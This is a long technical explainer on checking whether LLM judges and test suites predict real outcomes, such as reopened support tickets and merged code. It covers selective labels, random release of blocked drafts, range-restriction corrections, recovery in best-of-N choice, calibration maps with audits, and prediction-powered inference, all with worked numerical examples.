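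Lenders and payment companies can't see how the loans and charges they rejected would have turned out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing lending algorithms on approved applicants misrepresents the algorithms' accuracy for all applicants. Stripe, a payments company, warns merchants that they can't know which of the charges they blocked would have been fraudulent.

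Selective labels also make the next version of the scorer worse. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk Manapat gave while working at Stripe, describes a fraud model that blocked every payment with a risk score above 50. A model trained in the same way a year later performed much worse. The earlier model had blocked most of the obvious fraud, so the new one had no outcomes for those payments to learn from. Manapat argues that although criminals do adapt, this did not explain such a large drop.

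Statistical adjustment alone often can't repair this. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018), standard corrections for biased samples can fail even when the data include every relevant factor. If drafts below a strict cut-off are never sent, the sample contains nothing that could represent them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single estimate, rather than a range of possible values, only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. It also assumes that, among cases with the same recorded features, those with observed outcomes do not differ systematically from those without.

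### Sending some of the rejected outputs

A firm can make both assumptions true by sending a small random share of the drafts its judge would have blocked. It then weights each reply by the inverse of its chance of being sent. With *N* drafts in total, and *pᵢ* the chance that the firm sends draft *i*, the estimated share that would have closed their tickets is

(1/*N*) Σ *Yᵢ* / *pᵢ*,

where the sum runs over the drafts that the firm did send.

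Suppose the generator writes 10,000 drafts in a month. The judge passes 9,000, and 6,840 of those tickets (76%) stay closed. The firm also sends a random 5% of the 1,000 drafts the judge would block, and 35 of those 50 tickets stay closed. Each of the 50 drafts stands for 20 of the 1,000, so about 700 of the 1,000 tickets would have stayed closed if the firm had sent every draft. The estimated rate for all 10,000 drafts is (6,840 + 700)/10,000 = 75.4%.

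The judge therefore seems to be blocking replies that are nearly as good as the ones it passes. However, with only 50 drafts, the 95% margin of error on the 70% figure is about 13 points. After a year, with 600 released drafts and the same closing rate, the margin would be under four points. The firm could then say that the blocked replies are worse on average, but that most of them would have kept the ticket closed.

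Manapat recommends lowering the chance of release as a payment's risk score rises, to perhaps 1 in 10,000 at the top. The company learns a lot from releasing a payment just over the cut-off, because it is a close call, whereas a payment with the maximum score is almost certainly fraud and costs money to let through. But each payment released at 1 in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so his first estimates fluctuated as single payments entered and left the 90-day window. A firm that suspects its judge of being confidently wrong should release its lowest-scored drafts at a much higher rate, because such mistakes would be among them.

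The firm can reuse the weighted log to estimate what would happen with a cut-off of 2.5 or 3.5, or have a new judge grade the same drafts, without running another experiment. Agarwal and colleagues use the same weighting to estimate how a different decision rule would have performed, for example when choosing which of several solutions to suggest to a tech-support user. This weighting works when there are few options, but Landesberg and Narayan found that reweighted logs fail for long free text, because one generator rarely writes what another would have written.

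### Limits on random release

The firm should decide which low-scored drafts are safe to send before it draws any at random. It can send a curt or rambling reply, which wastes a few minutes of the customer's time. But it should block any reply that may misstate the refund policy, reveal another customer's data or give dangerous advice about an appliance, however much the firm might learn from sending it. The weighted estimate then covers only the drafts that were eligible for release, so the firm needs auditors to check whether the judge was right about the others.

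These tests cause losses. Manapat imagines a risk team that sets aside $10,000 a month for fraud losses it incurs on purpose. With support replies, some of the losses fall on customers who never agreed to take part, so the firm should at least send anyone who complains straight to a human agent.

Courts can't release defendants at random to test a risk score, so researchers have looked for variation that already exists. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses the fact that some decision-makers are stricter than others, so a defendant detained by one judge might have been released by another. Suppose two of the support firm's offices receive similar tickets, but one blocks drafts that score below 3 and the other blocks only those below 2.5. The more lenient office then supplies outcomes for drafts between 2.5 and 3, but neither office supplies any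 for drafts below 2.5. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling some of the gaps with human experts' judgments where the experts are consistent. This relies on the experts being right, which the firm can't check because it never observes the outcomes for those drafts.

### Correcting for a restricted range of scores

Selection also weakens the measured relationship between scores and outcomes. Psychologists know this problem from personnel testing, where an employer sees the job performance only of the applicants it hired. If all of them scored well on the entrance test, the differences between their scores are small, and other influences on performance hide the effect of the test. The usual correction is

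*r*_c = *rU* / √(1 + *r*²(*U*² − 1)),

where *r* is the correlation among the selected cases and *U* is the standard deviation of scores among all cases divided by the standard deviation among the selected ones.

Suppose an advertising team runs only its highest-scored texts. The scores of all drafts have a standard deviation of 0.8, those of the texts it ran have one of 0.4, and the correlation between score and sales is 0.20. Then *U* = 2 and

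*r*_c = (0.20 × 2) / √(1 + 0.04 × 3) = 0.40 / 1.058 ≈ 0.38.

If scores are normally distributed, *U* = 2 means the team ran only about the top quarter of its drafts. The support judge blocks the bottom tenth, so its *U* would be about 1.2, and the correction would raise 0.20 only to 0.24.

The formula assumes that the average outcome rises in a straight line with the score and that outcomes are equally scattered around the line at every score. A yes-or-no outcome can't fully meet the second assumption, because its variance, *p*(1 − *p*), changes with its average, *p*. Le and Schmidt (2006) add that the formula applies only when selection depends on the score alone. If the advertising team also rejected texts that a manager disliked, it would need a different formula.

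Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, tested an alternative to the standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes. They fitted a curve to the observed cases that gives the probability of success at each score, used it to fill in plausible values for the missing outcomes, and repeated this 20 times to reflect the uncertainty. They then averaged the 20 correlations between score and outcome. In simulations with 500 cases each, where selection depended on the score and the outcome was naturally yes-or-no, the formula's mean squared error was 2 to 10 times that of their method. Their method also estimates the success rate among all cases, which the formula does not. But when only the top 10% of cases had outcomes, their method underestimated the correlation by about 0.1, roughly twice the formula's error.

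Both methods assume that the pattern above the cut-off continues below it. If the support judge wrongly gives very low grades to short replies that customers would find clear, neither method can reveal the error, because those replies are never sent and have no recorded outcomes. The methods can help estimate how much the filter has weakened a correlation, but the firm has to release some blocked drafts to find out whether the judge was right to block them.

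Using a value of *U* from somewhere else causes further errors. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) accept the formulas but argue that personnel researchers had long applied large corrections to studies of existing employees, whom employers had not selected using the test being studied. Their 2022 review lowered the estimated validity of general mental ability tests from 0.51 to 0.31, and overcorrection was one reason its estimates were lower. They advise against correcting without a sound estimate of the restriction. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* objects that most of their new estimates are in effect uncorrected.

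The support firm can avoid much of this argument by storing the grades of blocked drafts so that it can calculate *U* directly. It should be careful when it tests a new judge on replies that the old judge selected. That selection may hardly restrict the new judge's scores, in which case applying the old judge's *U* would make the new judge look more valid than it is.

### Waiting for late outcomes

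The firm has to use the same waiting window for every case. Agarwal and colleagues used ten minutes for clicks on MSN stories. Manapat describes a 60-day wait at Stripe, because cardholders may take weeks to notice a fraudulent charge. Without a fixed window, options that produce quick responses have an advantage. Agarwal and colleagues warn that fast clicks can temporarily bias a system towards clickbait.

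The firm should not count a case as a failure until the window closes. Suppose 10% of customers who talk to an AI sales agent buy something within 30 days, half of them in the first week. A week after launch, a new generator that is as good as the old one would show a purchase rate of at most 5%. If the firm counts everyone who hasn't bought yet as a lost sale, it may abandon the new generator for no good reason. Once a customer's 30 days are over, the firm can record a 0 if they haven't bought anything.

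With reopened tickets, the same error favours the new generator. Suppose that, with either generator, customers reopen 15% of tickets within five days and 25% within 14. Five days after launch, at least 85% of the new generator's tickets will still be closed, compared with 75% of the old generator's tickets that have had the full 14 days.

The firm also shouldn't count reopened tickets immediately while waiting 14 days for the rest, because then every case counted from the past two weeks would be a failure. It should keep every ticket out of the analysis until day 14, even one reopened on day 2. If it can't wait that long, it can compare tickets from both generators at the same age, for example by the share reopened within five days. This comparison is fair only if the new generator doesn't change how long customers take to come back, as it would if it persuaded them to wait for a refund.

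### How many outcomes are enough

The earlier rule of thumb for sample size, 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², follows from the random variation in a proportion. With *n* replies in each group, or *arm*, of an experiment, the difference between the two success rates has a standard error of about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, *d* must be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives 15.7*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*², and rounding 15.7 up to 16 gives the rule.

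Suppose the firm hopes that a change will raise the share of resolved tickets from 75% to 77%. With *p* at the midpoint, 0.76, and *d* = 0.02, it needs

16 × 0.76 × 0.24 / 0.0004 ≈ 7,300 replies per arm,

or 14,600 in total. At 10,000 tickets a month, that takes about six weeks, plus the 14-day wait. A team with 300 tickets a month would need four years.

These figures hold only if the replies are independent. Manapat points out that a fraudster whose card is declined will often try again, so several payments may be one event. He therefore recommends randomising whole checkout sessions. The support firm should likewise make one random choice per conversation and count each conversation as one case. If some customers open many tickets, it should randomise by customer.

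A smaller team can still detect large effects. At 300 tickets a month, it would have 300 per arm after two months, enough to detect a difference of about ten percentage points. That is too few to confirm a modest improvement, but it could reveal a change that does serious damage. By the same rule, detecting a correlation of *r* between scores and outcomes requires about 8/*r*² cases in total, or about 200 for a correlation of 0.2. The team still needs to guard against confounding, for example by randomising between drafts.

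The team can also reduce noise by comparing tickets of the same type, although this may help less than expected. In the earlier example, the closing rate differs by 30 points between ticket types, yet accounting for type reduces the required sample by only 12%.

A better option may be to combine a small experiment with replay. Jin and Syrgkanis show how to estimate the value of several generators from an experiment that assigns them to users at random. A team uses the experiment to estimate *r*\*(*x*, *a*), the expected outcome of output *a* for input *x*. It then runs each generator again on stored inputs and averages the estimates of *r*\* over the new outputs. In their proof, the validity of the comparison doesn't depend on the ordinary log, which can only reduce random error, for example by providing a rough prediction that the experiment then corrects.

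The proof requires that the stored input include everything that affected the generator, and that the replayed outputs fall within the range the experiment covered. It applies only to single replies. In a longer conversation, a customer's impatience affects their follow-up messages, which changes the generator's later replies and brings the confounding back. Jin and Syrgkanis tried six ways of using the data on summarisation and coding tasks, and none was best in every case.

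Small samples can also be enough to rank generators when the labels are less noisy than customer behaviour. Landesberg and Narayan compared five generators on nearly 5,000 prompts. With trusted labels for only 5% of the prompts, their method ranked 99% of the pairs of generators correctly. Those labels came from GPT-5, and a team that relied on reopened tickets would need more labels because tickets are a noisier measure.

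## Testing whether the scorer predicts outcomes

Once the support firm has outcomes attached to grades, it can check whether the two agree. The simplest way is to split the tickets by score and outcome and count each combination. Suppose the firm calls an average grade of 4 or more high, and its log holds 1,000 tickets:

| | Ticket stayed closed | Customer reopened it |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 560 | 140 |
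| Low score | 210 | 90 |

The 90 tickets with a low score and a bad outcome mostly indicate a problem with the generator. It wrote poor replies and the judge scored them low, so the remedy is output refinement. The 140 high-scored replies that failed and the 210 low-scored replies that worked are harder to interpret. The judge may have misgraded them, the outcome may have been due to chance, or reopened tickets may be a poor measure of what the firm wants.

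Some customers reopen a ticket even after a perfect reply, because something else breaks. The firm can estimate how many by looking at replies that auditors have confirmed as correct and complete. If customers reopen 12% of those tickets, they would have reopened about 84 of the 700 high-scored tickets even with a flawless judge, which leaves about 56 reopened tickets to explain.

### Reading the disagreements

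To find the causes, someone who knows the firm's policies has to read a random sample of perhaps 50 tickets from each cell. They should assess each reply before seeing its grade or outcome, since almost any reply looks flawed to someone who knows that the customer came back. They should then compare their assessment with the grade and the outcome, and write down why the three differ.

A high-scored reply might fail because it tells the customer to press a button that the firm removed last month. This is a scorer error, because the judge had no information about the change. Another reply might be correct but fail because the customer's replacement part got lost in the post, which is noise. A third might count as a failure because the customer wrote "thanks, that worked" and the ticket system treated the message as reopening the ticket. This is an error in the outcome measure, which the firm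 can fix by excluding such messages. Noise averages out as the firm collects more tickets, but a faulty measure keeps producing the same error in the same kind of case.

A judge might give a low score to a reply containing only a link because it seems incomplete, even though the link was all the customer needed. Similarly, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* warns that tests taken from open-source projects can be too strict, because their writers wanted to check one particular change, not every valid solution. But a low score with an apparently good outcome can also mean that the judge was right and the customer gave up.

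The reader should also sample the two cells where the score and the outcome agree. Both can be wrong in the same way, as with the false promise of a refund, and only an auditor would find the error. Some tickets with low scores and bad outcomes may also be ones that no reply could have helped, such as those sent during an outage.

### Three questions that need different statistics

Whether a scorer "predicts outcomes" depends on what the firm uses it for.

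| Question | Decision it supports | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Does the scorer rank generators correctly? | Which generator to deploy | Correlation between generators' average scores and average outcomes |
| Does it rank outputs for the same input correctly? | Which draft to send | Correlation within inputs, or recovery (defined below) |
| Does it predict the level of the outcome? | Where to set a cut-off, how many tickets to expect back | Gap between predicted and actual rates at each score |

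A judge can rank generators well even if it ranks individual drafts badly. Suppose it picks the better of two drafts only 55% of the time. If its errors are random, they cancel out over thousands of tickets, and the better generator gets the higher average score.

A judge can also pick the best draft from each generator but rank the generators wrongly. Suppose it scores drafts higher for using bullet points, which one generator always uses and the other never does. It may still pick the best of four drafts from either generator, since all four have the same format. But if the generator that uses bullet points writes worse drafts, the judge will still rank it first when the added score for bullet points outweighs the difference in quality.

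A judge can also get both rankings right and still give scores that are misleading when read as predictions. If staff take a score of 4.5 out of 5 to mean that 90% of tickets will stay closed, and only 60% do, the firm needs to remap the scores but can keep the judge.

The amount of evidence also differs. A million tickets from three generators give a precise average for each generator, but only three pairs of generators to compare.

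### Recovery

For choosing between drafts, a useful measure is *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the scorer achieves:

recovery = (chosen − random) / (best − random)

Here *chosen*, *random* and *best* are the average values of the outputs obtained by using the scorer, picking at random, and always picking the best. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives an example with four candidates whose quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick is worth 0.7425 on average, so always picking the best would gain 0.1575.

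| What the judge does | Average quality of the pick | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best | 0.90 | 100% |
| Ties the top two, so that chance decides | 0.80 | 37% |
| Ties all four | 0.7425 | 0% |
| Picks the second best | 0.70 | −27% |

The result in the last row is poor because only one candidate stood out and the judge did not choose it. For a whole dataset, the analyst averages each of the three quantities over all inputs before dividing.

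The support firm can't compute recovery from its log, because each customer receives only one draft. It can measure the numerator with an experiment that sends the judge's highest-scoring draft on half the tickets and a random draft on the other half. If 77% of tickets stay closed in the first group and 75% in the second, the judge adds two percentage points. Detecting that difference takes about 7,300 tickets in each group, by the rule of thumb used earlier. The denominator depends on the value of every draft, so experts would have to label all the drafts for a sample of tickets.

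### A judge with a correlation of 0.47

Landesberg measured recovery on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Each prompt had four responses from Meta's Llama models. Two came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. GPT-5 graded every response from 0 to 100. The standard of comparison was a quality score between 0 and 1 supplied with the data. That score is not a downstream outcome, and Landesberg acknowledges that it is a proxy for true quality.

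Across all the responses, the judge's grades had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But when the response with the highest grade was picked, recovery was only 21.0% (95% confidence interval: 18.9% to 23.3%). The response picked this way was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick.

As with the easy and hard tickets, the overall correlation mostly reflected differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

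The overall correlation *r* combines agreement between prompts, *r*_b, with agreement within them, *r*_w:

*r* = *r*_b √(*B*_S *B*_O) + *r*_w √(*W*_S *W*_O)

*B* and *W* are the shares of variance between and within prompts, for the judge's scores (S) and the reference scores (O). In this dataset, 26% of the judge's variance and 19% of the reference's was within prompts. The second term is therefore 0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19), or about 0.06. The other 0.41 of the 0.47 came from both sets of scores tending to be higher on the same prompts.

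Ties made the problem worse. GPT-5 could have used 101 grades but used only about 20, and it gave both responses the same grade in 66.5% of pairs. When several responses share the top grade, the choice among them is random.

An easy test set can hide all this. The data included a fifth response to each prompt, from a model that Landesberg had set up to be unhelpful. Including it in the analysis raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge had become no better at telling similar responses apart. The support firm should therefore test its judge on the kind of drafts it has to choose between.

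Recovery also depends on the judge. Landesberg tested five other judges on 500 of the prompts. Llama-3.3-70B recovered 18.6%, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 47.7% and GPT-5.2 recovered 69.4%. For all five, the correlation was higher overall than within prompts. In a pilot closer to the support firm's situation, one generator wrote all four responses and GPT-4.1-mini chose among them. The overall correlation was 0.70 and recovery was 2.2%, but the pilot had only 24 prompts and used another language model's grades as the reference.

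### Possible remedies

To reduce ties, Landesberg showed the judge two responses at once and asked which was better. Across 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Some pairs included a deliberately bad response, which inflates the 61.2% figure, but Landesberg tested both methods on the same pairs.

The benefit did not carry over to a stricter test in which the judge compared every pair among four responses. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery fell from 26.2% with ordinary grades to 12.3% with comparisons, and GPT-5's fell from 79.8% to 68.6%. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost). These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is far above its 21.0% on the main benchmark, so a firm can't assume that recovery measured on one sample will hold on another.

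Averaging several grades from the judge breaks many ties. On 500 prompts, averaging five grades per response raised the judge's accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Regrading only the top two responses, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 grades per prompt instead of 20.

A firm can also pass difficult choices to a more reliable judge or a human expert. The gap between the top two grades is a poor way to identify them because it is nearly always zero. Landesberg instead asked the judge for a range around each grade and passed on the prompts with the widest ranges. Passing on a quarter of the prompts this way captured 26% of the gain from ideal routing, compared with 5% when using the gap between grades. The judge's ranges were too narrow (its "95%" ranges contained the reference score 74% of the time), but their relative widths were still informative.

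Remapping the scores doesn't help with this problem. A map that preserves their order doesn't change which output the judge scores highest. In Landesberg's tests, such a map improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but had almost no effect on recovery.

He estimates that a within-prompt correlation of roughly 0.42 is needed to recover half the possible gain from four responses, and roughly 0.76 to recover three-quarters. These figures may be optimistic, because by his estimates a correlation of 0.17 is enough to recover 25%, yet the main judge had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered only 21.0%.

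### Running judges on finished experiments

A firm can test whether a scorer ranks generators correctly by comparing its rankings with the results of finished A/B tests, in which the firm randomly assigned users to one of two versions. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals*, published in May 2026, describes this comparison as the last step of an "evaluation funnel". Teams first use LLM judges to check whether each change does what they intended and to discard weak candidates. They then run A/B tests on the promising ones to find out whether users benefit. Afterwards, they run the judges on outputs from both versions and check whether users did better with the version the judges preferred.

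Spotify gives the example of a team whose judge flags recommendations that could damage a user's trust, such as one that doesn't suit them at all. The team fixes the patterns the judge finds, and the number of flagged recommendations drops. If an A/B test then shows better long-term engagement, the judge is measuring something that matters to users. If engagement doesn't change, the judge may be measuring something else, or the test may have been too small or too short to detect the benefit.

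The last step is useful because judges miss many problems. Spotify teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments to avoid harming secondary measures such as session length, crash rates or retention, and no judge or other offline check had flagged those problems. Spotify ships an improvement after only about 12% of its A/B tests. Scorers can also miss gains. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, evaluations by the coding company Qodo showed no improvement, although according to Spotify the model was much better at longer tasks.

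The support firm could do the same by calculating, for each finished test, the difference between the two versions in average score and in the share of tickets that stayed closed. Even with random assignment, one version may get more easy tickets by chance, which would raise both its scores and its closing rate. It is therefore safer to have both versions answer the same stored tickets and grade those replies.

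Most tests will be of little use for evaluating the judge because the outcomes barely differ. Suppose the firm has finished 40 tests, 15 of them with a clear winner, and the judge ranked the winner higher in 11. That is 73%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 89%. The firm should read outputs from the four tests the judge got wrong, since the errors may share a cause, such as a preference for long replies. If the judge also chose which versions to test, the firm has to account for that selection.

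Spotify's account shows how a company can organise the comparison between its judges and its A/B tests. It gives no figures for how often the two agree, so it does not show how well the judges perform.

### Code that passes its tests

For AI-written code, the scorer is often a test suite, and a natural outcome to compare it with is whether a project's maintainers merge (accept) the change. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has made this comparison twice.

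In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects without seeing the tests. Its changes passed all the tests in 38% of attempts. Researchers then read 15 of the changes, and none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, and only one of those got the core function wrong. But all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that fixing these four would take 26 minutes on average, compared with the 1.3 hours the maintainers had originally spent on the tasks.

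All 11 changes that failed the tests had faulty core functions, so in this small sample the tests were a fair guide to whether the code worked. Other faults were about as common in changes that passed as in those that failed. To detect those faults, the project would need another scorer, such as an LLM judge for documentation.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) without being told who or what had written each one. The PRs were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software issues that uses tests to grade solutions. They came from five models: an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

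The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34 of 100 AI changes that pass the tests, the adjusted rate is 50%. They would reject 66 of those AI changes, compared with 32 of 100 already-merged human changes. This human baseline serves the same purpose as the support firm's 12%, which estimates how often good replies have bad outcomes.

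After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Across all attempts, including those that failed, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Some rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and better tests might have caught them. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which tests rarely check.

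METR also looked for good changes that the tests had rejected and found them on only one of 27 issues. But it did not choose those cases at random, and OpenAI also reports overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not hold for 2026 models. METR's *Notes*, an index of its shorter studies, lists no later comparison of this kind. METR found weak evidence that the gap was growing over time, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that were the best available at their release.

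Merge rates in everyday use look much higher. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* (2026) describes a study of 25,264 pull requests that AI agents opened on GitHub between May and July 2025. Projects merged 81.2% of those handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. But in 78.9% of all cases, a single developer reviewed the agent's code, made any needed fixes and merged the result. A team that compared scores of the agent's original code with these merges would credit the agent with the developer's repairs. The study also didn't cover reverts or later bug fixes, which would show whether problems appeared after merging.

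## Correcting scores with a calibration map

A calibration map, the function *f* from the opening section, converts the support judge's grades into predicted outcomes. For tickets graded 4, it predicts the share that will stay closed, which the firm can't read from the grade alone. The firm fits the map to past tickets whose outcomes it knows. To assess a new generator before any outcomes arrive, the firm has it answer stored messages, grades the replies with the judge and averages the map's predictions. This is a surrogate index with the judge's grade as its only signal.

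### Isotonic regression

Suppose the firm rounds grades to whole numbers and has the same number of past tickets at each score.

| Score | Share of tickets that stayed closed | Fitted map |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.75 |

The observed shares rise up to a score of 4 and then dip at 5. If the firm believes that a higher grade never means a worse reply, it can treat the dip as noise. *Isotonic regression* finds the map with the smallest sum of squared errors among those that never fall as the score rises. The usual procedure, *pooling adjacent violators*, works from the lowest score to the highest. Whenever a share is lower than the one before, it merges the two scores and gives both the average of their shares. Here scores 4 and 5 both get (0.78 + 0.72)/2 = 0.75. If the scores had unequal numbers of tickets,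 the average would be weighted by those numbers.

One merger can trigger another. If replies with a score of 5 had closed only 55% of their tickets, scores 4 and 5 would merge at 0.665. That is below the 0.70 for score 3, so all three would merge at 0.677. Merging leaves the overall average unchanged (0.63 in the table), so the predictions are right on average for the tickets used to fit the map.

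Whether the dip is noise depends on the amount of data. With 100 tickets at each score, a dip of six points is about one standard error. With 1,000, it is about three standard errors, and the firm should look for a cause before smoothing it away. The judge might, for example, give its top grade to any long reply. Landesberg and Narayan deal with this by combining the grade and the length of the reply into a single index and fitting the isotonic map to that index.

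The map can change which generator looks better. Suppose generators A and B answer the same stored messages:

| | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Score 5 | Average score | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% | 3.7 | 0.720 |
| B | 20% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 4.0 | 0.705 |

B has the higher average score because half its replies score 5. But the map predicts no better outcome for a 5 than for a 4, while its prediction for a 2 is 15 points lower than for a 3. B has twice as many 2s, so its average prediction is lower. A straight-line map, *f*(*S*) = α + β*S*, cannot produce this reversal if β is positive, because the generator with the higher average score always gets the higher average prediction.

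### Auditing the map for a new generator

The prediction for B assumes that B's replies close as many tickets as the old generator's replies with the same score. This assumption can fail even if the messages are identical, because B may write in a style that the judge overrates. To check, the firm sends a random sample of B's replies, waits for the outcomes and calculates the residual *Y* − *f*(*S*) for each. The average residual estimates the map's error for B and should be close to zero if the assumption holds. Landesberg and Narayan recommend this audit for every new generator, with 50 to 200 labelled cases each.

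Suppose 62% of 200 such tickets stay closed, but the map predicted 70.5%. The average residual is −0.085, which is about 2.5 times its standard error of about √(0.62 × 0.38/200) = 0.034. The firm should conclude that the map does not carry over to B. It can fit a new map with B's outcomes or stop quoting predictions for B. It could also subtract 0.085 from each prediction, but Landesberg and Narayan prefer a new map because subtraction corrects only the average.

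Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, shows how little it takes to mislead a comparison. In his example, a judge passes 90% of the good replies from the old generator and wrongly passes 5% of the bad ones. The new generator raises the share of good replies from 63% to 65%, but the judge recognises only 87% of its good replies. The pass rates are then

old: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%

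new: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%

A real two-point improvement shows up as a quarter-point loss, and grading more replies would only make the firm more certain of that wrong result.

The audit is best at catching large errors, so a generator that passes it may still have a faulty map. With 50 tickets instead of 200, B's gap would have been only 1.2 standard errors. Even with 200, an error must be at least about ten points for the firm to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The predicted difference between A and B is 1.5 points, and detecting an error of that size would take about 7,000 outcomes. By then the firm would have done much of the work of an ordinary experiment.

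Errors can also cancel out. The map might predict too much for billing disputes and too little for forgotten passwords, leaving an average residual of zero, so the firm should also check residuals by ticket type and score. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, 2026) proposes a similar test for each arm of a past experiment. The paper describes the test as a way to refute a map, because a map that passes on old changes can still fail on a new one.

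### Causal Judge Evaluation

Landesberg and Narayan combine the map, the audit and an estimate of uncertainty in a method called Causal Judge Evaluation. They tested it on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five generators, or "policies", like those in Landesberg's recovery tests: Llama 3.3 70B, a copy with a different random seed, a copy with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B and a deliberately unhelpful generator. GPT-4.1-nano graded every response. GPT-5, which costs about 16 times as much, supplied the trusted labels, and they gave the method only some of them.

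Landesberg and Narayan call GPT-5's grades the "oracle", but the grades are a stronger model's assessments, and the experiment used no user outcomes. GPT-5 read the same text as the judge, comes from the same company and may share some of its biases. The experiment therefore tests whether the statistical method works, not whether a judge's grades can predict what customers do.

The 99% ranking accuracy mentioned earlier was for the full set of prompts, with labels for 5% of them. The average across all sample sizes and label shares was 94%. The ranking was fairly easy, since the raw grades already ranked 91% of pairs correctly and four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful generator.

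The method cost $4.05, about 14 times less than the $55 it would have cost to label everything with GPT-5. Much of the saving comes from using one map for all five generators. The cost falls by a factor of 8.8 for a single generator, and by only 3.5 with labels for 25% of the prompts. These figures exclude the audits, which Landesberg and Narayan expect to add 10–20% at first.

Calibration made a bigger difference to the confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Intervals based on the raw grades contained it in none of 50 runs, because they were narrow and centred on the wrong value. Fitting a map but treating it as exact raised the share of intervals containing the true value, called coverage, to between 15% and 52%. A map based on a few labels is uncertain, so Landesberg and Narayan resampled the prompts 2,000 times,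 refitted the map each time and corrected the result with the average residual. Coverage then reached about 95%, excluding the unhelpful generator.

They left the unhelpful generator out because the map, fitted to the standard Llama model, overestimated its quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The audit caught this error, and the other three new generators passed. A generator built to be bad is an easy test, but the audit also found a subtler failure on a set of programming problems. When GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, the map overestimated the code's success on unit tests by 0.065.

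### Why reweighting old logs failed

Landesberg and Narayan also tried to evaluate the new generators without having them write anything. They took the standard model's responses and gave more weight to those that a new generator was more likely to have written. This ranked only 38% of the pairs correctly, worse than chance. Smoothing the weights so that a few responses no longer dominated raised the figure to 47%.

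One problem was that the weights were inaccurate. They depend on the probability that each model would produce a given text, and the software estimated those probabilities unreliably. For the copy of the standard model with a different seed, all responses should have had nearly equal weights. Instead, the weights varied so much that the effective sample size was only 26% of the actual size.

Accurate weights wouldn't have been enough either, because only 19% to 49% of the old responses resembled what the three genuinely different generators typically write. Landesberg and Narayan recommend at least 70%. Combining the reweighted log with fresh responses did no better than using the fresh responses alone (94.1% versus 94.4%).

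### Prediction-powered inference

An audit uses the average residual to decide whether to trust the map. *Prediction-powered inference* adds the residual to the estimate, so that the estimate is valid even if the map is wrong. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), the method dates from 2023 and combines a small labelled sample with predictions for a large unlabelled one. With *N* graded replies, of which the firm knows the outcomes of a separate random sample of *n*, the estimated success rate is

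(1/*N*) Σ *f*(*Sᵢ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*Yⱼ* − *f*(*Sⱼ*)).

The first term is the average prediction for the large sample, and the second is the average residual for the small one.

Suppose the firm has graded 10,000 of B's replies, for which the map predicts an average of 0.705, and knows the outcomes of another 200. By chance, those 200 have slightly better grades, so the map predicts an average of 0.72 for them, but 62% of their tickets stay closed. The estimate is 0.705 + (0.62 − 0.72) = 0.605. The simple average of 0.62 was slightly too high because it did not adjust for the sample's better grades.

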